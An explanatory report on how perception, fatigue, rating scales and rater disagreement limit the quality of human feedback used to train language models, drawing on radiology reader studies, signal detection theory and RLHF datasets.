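# How perception, attention and viewing conditions limit the quality of human feedback for AI training

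## How human judgments become training data, and how their errors are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, to produce outputs that people prefer. It depends on raters, people whom a developer pays or asks to judge data or AI outputs. Developers also use raters to test finished systems. Raters work at a screen, sometimes through thousands of items, and like anyone doing such work, they overlook things, get tired and rush. Researchers have done far less to measure how much this matters in AI than in radiology, where they have compared doctors' readings of X-ray images since at least the 1940s.

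### From one comparison to a trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, illustrates what a rater does. In each comparison, the rater sees a user's request, any conversation that led up to it, and two answers by different language models. The request and conversation average about 2,600 characters and each answer about 1,700, so a typical item is roughly a thousand words long. The rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, ticks boxes for particular faults such as missing information, and writes a paragraph justifying the helpfulness score. The rater then compares the two answers on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and gives a sentence or two of reasons. Raters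 may use a search engine to check facts but may not use AI tools.

The scale has no option for a tie, so a rater who finds the answers equal should slightly favour the shorter one. Other rules define which mistakes are serious. For example, if the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that names England and gets both right, because the user asked about the winner. Raters' recorded preferences therefore partly reflect the developer's instructions.

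The number of points on a rating scale and whether it allows ties both change the data. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale without ties for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, a five-point scale with a tie on a public comparison site, and thumbs up or down elsewhere.

A preference label records which output is better. Wang and colleagues filtered their labels before training on them. Three to five raters scored each item, and the researchers discarded the item if any rater had called both answers invalid. Otherwise they kept the three scores closest together, discarded the item if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. If four raters give +2, +2, +1 and −2, where a plus favours the second answer, the −2 is dropped, the rest average 1.67, and the item enters the dataset as a 2.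 The filter drops the fourth rater's score whether that rater was careless or was the only one to notice a false statement.

Training needs a score for far more outputs than any team could read, so developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

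Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same request, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Because the penalty depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

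*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single number captures quality, only the difference between two scores affects the choice, and labels are independent of one another and of the individual rater. Under these assumptions, a rater is inconsistent when two answers are close in quality, almost never errs when they are far apart, and errs at a rate that doesn't depend on skill, time of day or where the flaw appears on the page. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation because real labels also reflect fatigue, instructions and expertise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists circular preferences and disagreement between raters as further violations.

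Christiano and colleagues had raters compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. In an early correction for rater error, the researchers assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make some mistakes when the better option is obvious. This caps the predicted chance of a correct choice at 95%, however much better one clip is. But the correction uses the same 10% for every rater and every clip.

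The last step trains the AI system itself. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 and about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
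3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

The second stage saves time because ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. But each output appears in eight of those comparisons, so a rater who misreads one output can get up to eight labels wrong. The third stage uses no human labels, so how the system learns to answer prompts in that stage depends on what the reward model has generalised from earlier judgments.

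These judgments can have a large effect on a model's outputs. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on them to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Yet the study's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Labels with a right answer, and preferences

A rater can be factually wrong about whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a piece of code works. At the other extreme, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Developers use human preferences largely for questions like Lambert's. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can often train the model with that check instead of a rater.

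Most preference labels mix personal preference with judgments of fact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. That rater has expressed a preference and also missed a factual error. Wang and colleagues searched raters' written reasons for words related to accuracy and completeness, and found them in 49% of all reasons and 62% of those for science and engineering questions. Their word list was short, so the true shares are probably higher. At least half of these preferences therefore seem to depend partly on matters that a rater could get wrong.

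What counts as an error depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts, or, as representatives of the public, share authority over how the system should behave. If raters stand in for the designers, an error is a departure from what the designers would have said, and the natural test is to include gold items, which have known answers, among the others. If raters report on facts, their agreement is a reasonable though indirect sign of accuracy. If they represent a divided public, Coyne argues, agreement is the wrong check because there is no reason to expect it.

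A label can be wrong even when the judgment is purely a matter of taste. If a rater skims the second half of an answer and would have chosen differently after reading it, the label does not match the rater's own preference. Poor displays, wandering attention, fatigue and haste can all cause such errors. Researchers can look for them without an external correct answer by having the same person judge the same pair again with more time or a better view.

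### How a radiology reader study works

Radiologists usually test their own accuracy with a reader study, where "reader" means a radiologist acting as a rater. The organisers assemble cases with and without disease, establish the truth about each, and have several readers judge them all.

The independent truth is called the reference standard. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, the standard was laboratory examination of tissue for every lesion that a surgeon had removed or sampled. A lesion without a biopsy counted as benign only if it stayed stable or disappeared over at least 24 months of further imaging. Some studies have no such proof and instead use a panel of experts separate from the readers, which *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes as common. A panel is a weaker standard because the experts can miss the same things as the readers.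 Physical examination can also be wrong. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016), a review, notes that even colonoscopy, the supposed gold standard for checking X-ray examinations of the bowel, is subject to error.

Readers of medical images must not know which patients are ill, or how many, because that knowledge can affect what they find. In one study in Brady's review, reviewers looked at earlier mammograms of patients who were later found to have breast cancer. Those who read the images blind found evidence of cancer in 41% of them, while those who knew about the later findings saw it in 75%. Anyone who audits a rater's work already knowing the answer has the same advantage, and will tend to judge the rater too harshly.

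Organisers usually compare two conditions, such as two types of image, by having the same readers judge the same patients under both. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual precautions, which are a random order for each reader and often a gap of at least a month before a reader sees the same case again, so that memory does not help. The US Food and Drug Administration requires studies with several readers and many cases before it allows new imaging products on the market.

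Two numbers describe each reader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real defects the reader catches, and specificity is the share of sound cases the reader passes. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, sensitivity was the proportion of proven cancers for which the reader would have called the patient back, and specificity was the proportion of proven benign lesions for which the reader would not have. The same measures apply to someone checking AI answers for false statements.

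Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, because both depend on the cutoff for calling a case positive. The mammography study used a standard scale of suspicion and counted scores of 4 and 5 as positive. If it had also counted 3, sensitivity would have stayed the same or risen, and specificity would have stayed the same or fallen, with no change in what the readers saw. The ultrasound study therefore collected a graded score alongside each yes-or-no decision, which lets analysts calculate both numbers at every possible cutoff.

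### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, partly for radar, separates what an observer can see from how ready the observer is to report it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give the standard picture. Every item produces some amount of evidence for a defect in the observer's mind. Defective items produce more on average, but both kinds vary, so the two bell curves overlap. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, marks how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a defect. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", a word that radiologists already use for the share of defects caught.)

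An analyst can recover both quantities from two observed rates, the hit rate H (defects reported) and the false-alarm rate F (sound items reported as defective). *A dual role of prestimulus spontaneous neural activity in visual object recognition*, an experiment on recognising objects in images, uses the usual formulas:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. A rater who catches 84% of defects and wrongly flags 16% of sound items has Z values of about 1 and −1, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. A positive c means the rater is strict, reporting a defect only on strong evidence. The formula gives no finite value when a rate is zero, so when the experimenters saw no false alarms in N trials, they used a rate of 1/(2N) instead. By that rule, a rater who passes 20 sound gold items without a false alarm gets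 a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Twenty items are too few to show that the true rate is zero.

Now take three raters, all with d′ = 2, who each check the same 1,000 AI answers, of which 100 contain a false statement. The theory predicts these results:

| Rater | Criterion c | False statements missed (of 100) | Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 900) | All answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
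| Quick to flag | −0.5 | 7 | 278 | 72% |
| Neutral | 0 | 16 | 143 | 84% |
| Strict | 1 | 50 | 20 | 93% |

All three raters are equally able to tell a sound answer from a defective one. The strict rater misses about seven times as many false statements as the first but has the best overall score, because most of the answers are sound and the strict rater rarely flags those. A person who flagged nothing would score 90%. A developer who paid bonuses for percentage correct would therefore pay the strict rater the most, despite the missed defects.

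The remedy depends on whether the problem is the rater's sensitivity or criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two language models with equal sensitivity, meaning equal ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, can have very different criteria and need different corrections. The same is true of people. Clearer instructions or a different bonus may loosen a strict criterion, but they will do little for a rater who cannot see the flaw. That rater may need more time, a better display or more knowledge of the subject.

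Miss rates alone cannot distinguish a loss of discriminability from a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that a loss of discriminability lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. If there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, the two cannot be separated, which is a weakness in much of the research on long monitoring tasks.

Pairwise choice needs a slightly different calculation. The rater now has two answers, one better than the other, and picks whichever seems better. Each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, the averages lie d′ apart, and the difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2. The chance of a correct choice is therefore

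$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. With d′ = 1 the rater is right about 76% of the time. Halving d′ to 0.5 brings accuracy down to 64%, and doubling it to 2 brings it up to 92%. For a matter of taste, "right" means the choice that the rater would make if the random variation were gone.

The same rater, with d′ = 1 and a neutral criterion, would be right only 69% of the time when judging answers one at a time, so comparison has an advantage. Comparison also removes most of the problem of the criterion, though raters may instead tend to favour the first or second position. Wang and colleagues found little sign of this tendency, with an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

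The pairwise formula also connects the two fields because the area under the ROC curve, which radiologists often report, describes a pairwise choice. The curve plots hits against false alarms as the cutoff between positive and negative moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Under the bell-curve assumptions, an area of 0.76 corresponds to d′ = 1. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 76% chance of preferring one answer over another corresponds to a gap of about 1.15 points. Gaps on a reward model's scale therefore reflect how reliably raters told the answers apart, and the same real difference in quality will look smaller if the raters were tired or could not see it well.

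### Why radiology is a useful comparison, and where it is weak

In radiology, a biopsy, an operation or two years of follow-up often shows later whether a reading was correct. Hospitals also keep the images, so researchers can show the same case to new readers long after the first decision. Brady notes that this is much harder in most other branches of medicine.

This advantage belongs mainly to planned studies. In everyday practice, according to Brady, the judgment of colleagues, rather than proof from pathology, is usually the basis for deciding that a radiologist erred. Many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion, better called "discrepancies". The review gives a day-to-day error rate of 3–5%, but also cites an average of 30% from retrospective studies. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference standard and the mix of cases.

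Radiologists have also varied viewing conditions on purpose. In *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance*, seven radiologists read mammograms of 70 patients in four image versions, including digital images and film, for 1,960 readings in all. Biopsies and two years of follow-up established the correct diagnoses. Because the same radiologists read the same patients' mammograms in every version, differences between patients or between readers could not be mistaken for an effect of the format. An AI developer could use the same design by having the same raters compare the same pairs of answers on two different displays.

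The comparison between radiologists and people who rate language models is weak in three ways. First, radiologists look at images, whereas most raters read text. A tumour has a location in the image, but to notice a false claim a rater must read the sentence and know, or look up, the fact. Second, radiologists are doctors with years of specialist training, while raters are mostly contractors, whose qualifications range from a short screening test to a relevant degree. Third, a diagnosis can be checked against the truth, but a preference may have no correct answer. Radiology is therefore a safer guide to the direction of an effect, such as more misses under poor viewing conditions, than to its size. It is also a safer guide to how well raters catch factual mistakes in an AI's answer than to how they judge its style.

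## How much raters differ from one another and from themselves

In papers published from 1949 onward, the California radiologist L. Henry Garland showed that experienced colleagues often misread X-ray films. In *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) put the error rate Garland found at 33% for films that contained an abnormality, judged against the consensus of a group of experts. They believe the rate for abnormal images has not improved in the seventy years since, but they give an error rate of only about 4% for ordinary practice.

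Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. In Garland's example, 10 of 100 films are abnormal. A reader who misses three of the 10 and reports disease on two of the normal films has made five mistakes in 100 films, an error rate of 5%, but has missed 30% of the abnormal films. The 4% may also be somewhat too low, because it rests on review by colleagues rather than on proof.

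Garland's radiologists also disagreed with themselves about 20% of the time. Brady describes a 2010 experiment in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without knowing the original reports. The new reading differed in some major way from a colleague's report in 26% of cases, and from the radiologist's own report in 32%. With so few scans, the gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the radiologists agreed more with their own earlier reports than with their colleagues'. Studies of raters therefore need to measure both inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same item the same label, and intra-rater consistency, which is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions.

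### Ability and criterion among readers of the same images

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of them from women with cancer. On average, they caught 84% of the cancers (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 64% of the women without cancer (specificity). Among individual radiologists, sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and specificity from 34% to 85%.

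Some of this spread is due to chance. With only 30 cancers, 28 equally able readers would still range from roughly 70% to 97% in sensitivity. But on the 170 healthy women, chance would produce a range of only about 57% to 71%, so most of the spread in specificity must reflect real differences between readers. Part of the spread in specificity comes from how readers used the rating scale. More than half of the false alarms (959 of 1,728) were mammograms that a reader had put in category 3, "probably benign", which the researchers counted as positive. Counting it as negative would have raised average specificity from 64% to 84% and lowered average sensitivity from 84% to 74%.

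Seven of the radiologists did not routinely read mammograms. They caught about the same share of cancers as the other 21 (84% against 85%) but correctly cleared fewer healthy women (56% against 66%). The pooled rates give the occasional readers a discriminability d′ of about 1.2, against 1.4 for the regular readers, and a slightly looser criterion. The share of cancers caught would, on its own, have suggested that regular practice made no difference.

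Pathologists, whose diagnoses serve as the reference standard in many radiology studies, vary too. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 US pathologists each read 60 biopsies. The pathologists matched an expert panel on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, abnormal growth that falls short of cancer. A single average would have hidden how much of the disagreement was concentrated in this borderline category.

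Raters can make different decisions because they differ in ability or because they apply different criteria. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) separated these two causes in routine hospital work, where nobody has proof of the right answer for every patient. They studied radiologists reading chest X-rays for pneumonia in US hospitals for military veterans. Patients there are assigned to radiologists almost at random, so over many patients each radiologist sees much the same mix of illness. For each radiologist, they compared how often the radiologist diagnosed pneumonia with how often a patient without that diagnosis turned out to have pneumonia within days.

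The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more readily also missed more of it. If all the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in criterion, those who diagnosed it more readily would miss less, so some must be worse at telling the cases apart. In the economists' model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in decisions. The less skilled radiologists also had looser criteria. This makes sense if missing a pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, because someone who cannot tell the cases apart has to flag more of them to be safe. Requiring everyone to diagnose at the same rate would therefore help less than improving the skill of the weaker readers.

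A developer could use the same method on raters who check for unsafe answers. The developer would have to assign items to raters at random and use later evidence, such as an audit, to find which unsafe answers the raters missed.

### Whether ability is a trait or comes from training

If raters' ability differs this much, a developer would want to know whether to select for it or teach it. Research in radiology only partly settles this. Waite and colleagues point out that researchers usually infer a radiologist's expertise from rank and years of experience, and that training programmes do not test perception before or during the course.

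Several experiments have looked for a general visual talent behind radiologists' skill. In one, radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding the character hidden in the crowds of the *Where's Waldo* children's books. In another, radiologists from beginners to senior staff were equally good at finding hospitals on maps and picking out an odd shape. So what radiologists learn does not seem to carry over to other kinds of search. The Waldo result also counts against the idea that radiology attracts people with unusually good eyes, since such people should have beaten the laypeople. But it doesn't show whether inborn differences explain why some radiologists are better than others.

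Some evidence suggests that general visual ability matters at the start. Medical students who were good at spotting figures hidden in a drawing were also better at finding lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer, on chest X-rays. Residents (doctors in specialist training) and qualified radiologists showed no such link. In people with no training, scores on the Vanderbilt Chest Radiograph Test, in which people say which lung contains a nodule, correlated modestly with scores on a test of memory for unfamiliar objects. One study found that residents who were better at copying Lego models from a diagram got higher marks from their teachers, but nobody has repeated it. A plausible reading is that general ability helps beginners and that practice soon matters more. It is still unknown whether talent also limits how good a person can become.

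Training made no clear difference to error rates in one comparison of radiology specialists with residents. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (2023), Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues had two senior radiologists recheck 1,006 reports on injured limbs, about half by specialists and half by residents. Specialists had missed 5.7% of findings and residents 7.6%. Specialists had reported something that was not there in 2.8% of cases and residents in 3.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

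However, a study of this size could easily fail to detect a real gap. Specialists had a total error rate of 8.5% and residents 11.2%, and the margin of error around that difference runs from about one point in the residents' favour to six points in the specialists'. The specialists also had more of the difficult cases. They missed 33% of subtle abnormalities and the residents 51%, while on obvious ones they missed 5% and the residents 8%. With only 103 subtle cases, the difference on those was not significant either, but it fits a CT experiment described by Waite and colleagues, in which senior radiologists and advanced residents beat less experienced residents on faint lesions and all groups did about equally well on high-contrast ones. Expertise appears to help mainly on hard items, and it may also protect somewhat against tiredness.

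This suggests that developers should test prospective raters on the kind of item they will judge, and include enough subtle flaws to reveal differences between raters. A novice and an expert would score about the same on a test with only obvious errors.

### How often AI raters agree

Few preference items have a reference standard, so researchers usually report agreement instead of accuracy. The simplest measure is the percentage of items that two raters label the same way. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers more than 400,000 women in the English screening programme. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. They agreed more often about women without cancer, because most of those mammograms are plainly normal. Agreement was lower when one or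 both readers had a high recall rate, apparently because the additional women such readers recall differ from reader to reader.

Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two readers each recall 5% of women at random, they will agree on 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47. For preference pairs in which each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 95% gives a kappa of 0.90. But the correction has its own bias. In the English data, kappa was higher for women with cancer even though readers disagreed about them more. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles graded scales and more than two raters. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for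 chance agreement.

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, had passed a screening test that partly measured their ability to recognise harmful outputs. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a second group, hired without the test, agreed 77% of the time. These rates are no evidence that screening improved the labels, although the screened group may still have been more accurate.

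*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had picked its main crowdworkers by the quality of their writing, guessing that people who write well also judge well, and had not filtered them by the quality of their labels. Early on, about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could have a large effect. The researchers also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking on them.

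Some disagreement depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time when asked for a single overall preference, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately. Two people can see the same strengths and weaknesses in a response and still weigh them differently, which a single overall label doesn't show.

More recent figures are similar. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human raters approached 80% on 300 samples. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was highest for law (0.50) and for science and technology (0.48), where claims are easier to check, and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35).

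These percentages depend on how researchers treat ties, so they are not strictly comparable. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had computer science students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's dataset. Two students labeled each item, and they could choose "no preference". They gave the same answer on 59% of items, or 81% if a "no preference" from either student counts as agreement.

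Raters differ in how readily they call a tie, much as radiologists differ in how readily they call a scan abnormal. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, some experts never called a tie and one did so for 26% of pairs. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group. When the experts instead scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. Comparing pairs removes much of that variation, but the correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's still ranged from 0.78 to 0.92.

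It is less clear how much expertise improves preference labels. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 AI responses, and each person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (alpha 0.32). OpenAI's model o3 agreed more closely with the human average (0.58). The researchers read cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each item. This was an impression from reading cases, and the researchers knew which verdicts were o3's. None of these datasets provides a proper test, in which experts and non-experts would label the same pairs with known answers, as in a radiology reader study.

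### From agreement to an error rate

A simple calculation turns agreement into an error rate. Suppose that each pair has one right answer, that every rater picks the wrong one with the same probability e, and that one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

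An agreement rate of 73% implies that each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. The error rate is about 25% at 63% agreement and 11% at 80%. Radiologists have made similar estimates. Brady cites a study of emergency X-rays in which two readers had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases, with an estimated error rate of 3–6% per reader. The same calculation applied to those disagreement rates gives 2.6–4.7%.

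Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is between researchers and crowdworkers, so the 25% error rate applies only under the further assumption that both groups err equally often. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time.

The calculation also shows that agreement between raters is not an upper limit on a model's performance. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71% agreement as a practical ceiling, and concludes from its own model's 66% that most of the remaining error reflects ambiguous items. The model may have more room to improve than this comparison suggests. An agreement rate of 71% implies that each expert errs about 17% of the time, so a model that was always right would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. Even where no answer is right, a model that always picked the more popular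 answer would match a random rater at least as often as two raters match each other.

The assumptions behind the formula are doubtful, and two of them make its estimate of the error rate too low. One is that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the worse answer contains a convincing falsehood that every rater misses. The raters then agree on all of those pairs but choose the wrong answer. For overall agreement to be 73%, they must agree on 70% of the remaining pairs, which implies an 18% error rate there. Their total error rate is then about 27%, rather than the 16% the formula gives. The broken links in Anthropic's data are a likely example of such a shared mistake, since a broken link looks fine to any rater who doesn't check it.

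Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, offer a rare comparison of human judgments with a known answer. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, which showed a simulated figure trying to stand, walk or run. The simulator's reward formula determines which clip is better. If individuals erred independently, even at a rate of 25%, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one pair in a thousand. But the crowd's judgments did not always match the formula, and for walking, agreement fell in the last two of ten rounds, when the clips already looked close to the target.

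Either people made the same mistakes, or they cared about something the formula does not measure. The figure that learned to "walk" from the crowd's labels was running, with both feet off the ground. This suggests a shared mistake, since the crowd had failed to enforce the difference between a walk and a run.

The same experiment casts doubt on the assumption that raters err equally often on every pair, because Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the task becomes harder as the figure's behaviour improves. When difficulty varies, raters can make more errors than that assumption implies for the same rate of agreement. For example, raters who were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed on the other 54% would agree 73% of the time, with an average error rate of 27%. This matters more as AI systems get better, because raters will see fewer pairs with an obvious winner.

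If some pairs have no right answer, though, the formula counts errors where there are none. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of people prefer the less popular answer in every pair. Agreement is again 73%. Researchers can't use any agreement figure to distinguish this group from one that shares a single preference and misjudges 16% of the time. They have to ask the same people about the same pairs again.

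### Whether raters agree with themselves

Few studies have asked raters to repeat their comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies from an AI assistant that draws on a memory of its user, and ten of them repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This share was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better", but only 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

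The agreement formula fits one rater judging the same comparison twice better than it fits two different raters, because the rater's own stable preference can take the place of the right answer. A consistency of 68% means that each choice has about a 20% chance of going against that preference. The chance is 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten people and 75 comparisons, and a rater who remembered the earlier choice would look more consistent than they should. Even so, the estimates suggest that much of the disagreement in preference data could come from variation within each person.

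Changing the form of the question has a similar effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did the task twice, once choosing between two answers and once scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice in 60% of cases, almost exactly the rate at which two different students agreed. The items that caused strong disagreement were also mostly different in the two versions, so a developer who discards items with split votes may be discarding ones that would not have split raters in another format.

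Raters can also be consistent with themselves but disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every rater came within one point of their first rating. But they agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning (alpha 0.33), and somewhat better about similarity of form (0.61). Although a one-point margin is generous on a five-point scale, these raters seem to have had fairly steady standards that differed from person to person. Averaging their scores would have hidden those differences.

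### When a label may not record a preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to argue that many RLHF labels do not reflect real preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related, as if many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Later experiments found that people often form a preference only when asked, so wording and context affect it.

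The researchers distinguish four types of response. They illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored, 136 pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then narrowed these down to 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all exactly the same, and sorted them by type:

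| Type of response | What lies behind the score | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demanded an answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot, from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
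| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political opinion: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The counts do not show how common each type is in RLHF data, because the researchers classified only inconsistent scores. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers reasoned that nobody can have a stable preference about a greeting, so they labeled all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, though carelessness could have produced the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. This suggests that carelessness does not explain all of the inconsistency, but it could still explain any given case.

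In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. Across all raters, the first version averaged 80 and the second 65. Random errors would have cancelled out, so the wording shifted the group as a whole. For the other two pairs, the averages barely differed.

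To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, the researchers had to identify inconsistent raters. PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so they used an indirect measure:

1. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each rater and each theme with at least five ratings, they calculated how much the rater's scores varied within the theme.
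3. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated requests.
4. They split the raters at the median ratio.

The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65, so inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient. The researchers simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. According to the main text, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

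The paper's appendix gives lower numbers. Of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, 17 (about 11%) changed labels when the panels contained only consistent raters, and 11 changed when they contained only inconsistent ones. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure of 18.6% comes from. If so, the headline figure combines two different experiments, and removing the inconsistent raters accounts for only the 11%. That is still a lot for safety labels, but it meant dropping half of all raters.

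The measure of inconsistency has a more basic weakness, which is that requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A question about how schools store grades and one about how to steal them might both come under privacy. A careful rater would score them far apart and so look inconsistent, while someone who gave every privacy request an 80 would look reliable. Some of the lenient raters may have judged each request on its merits. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by these measures would improve a reward model.

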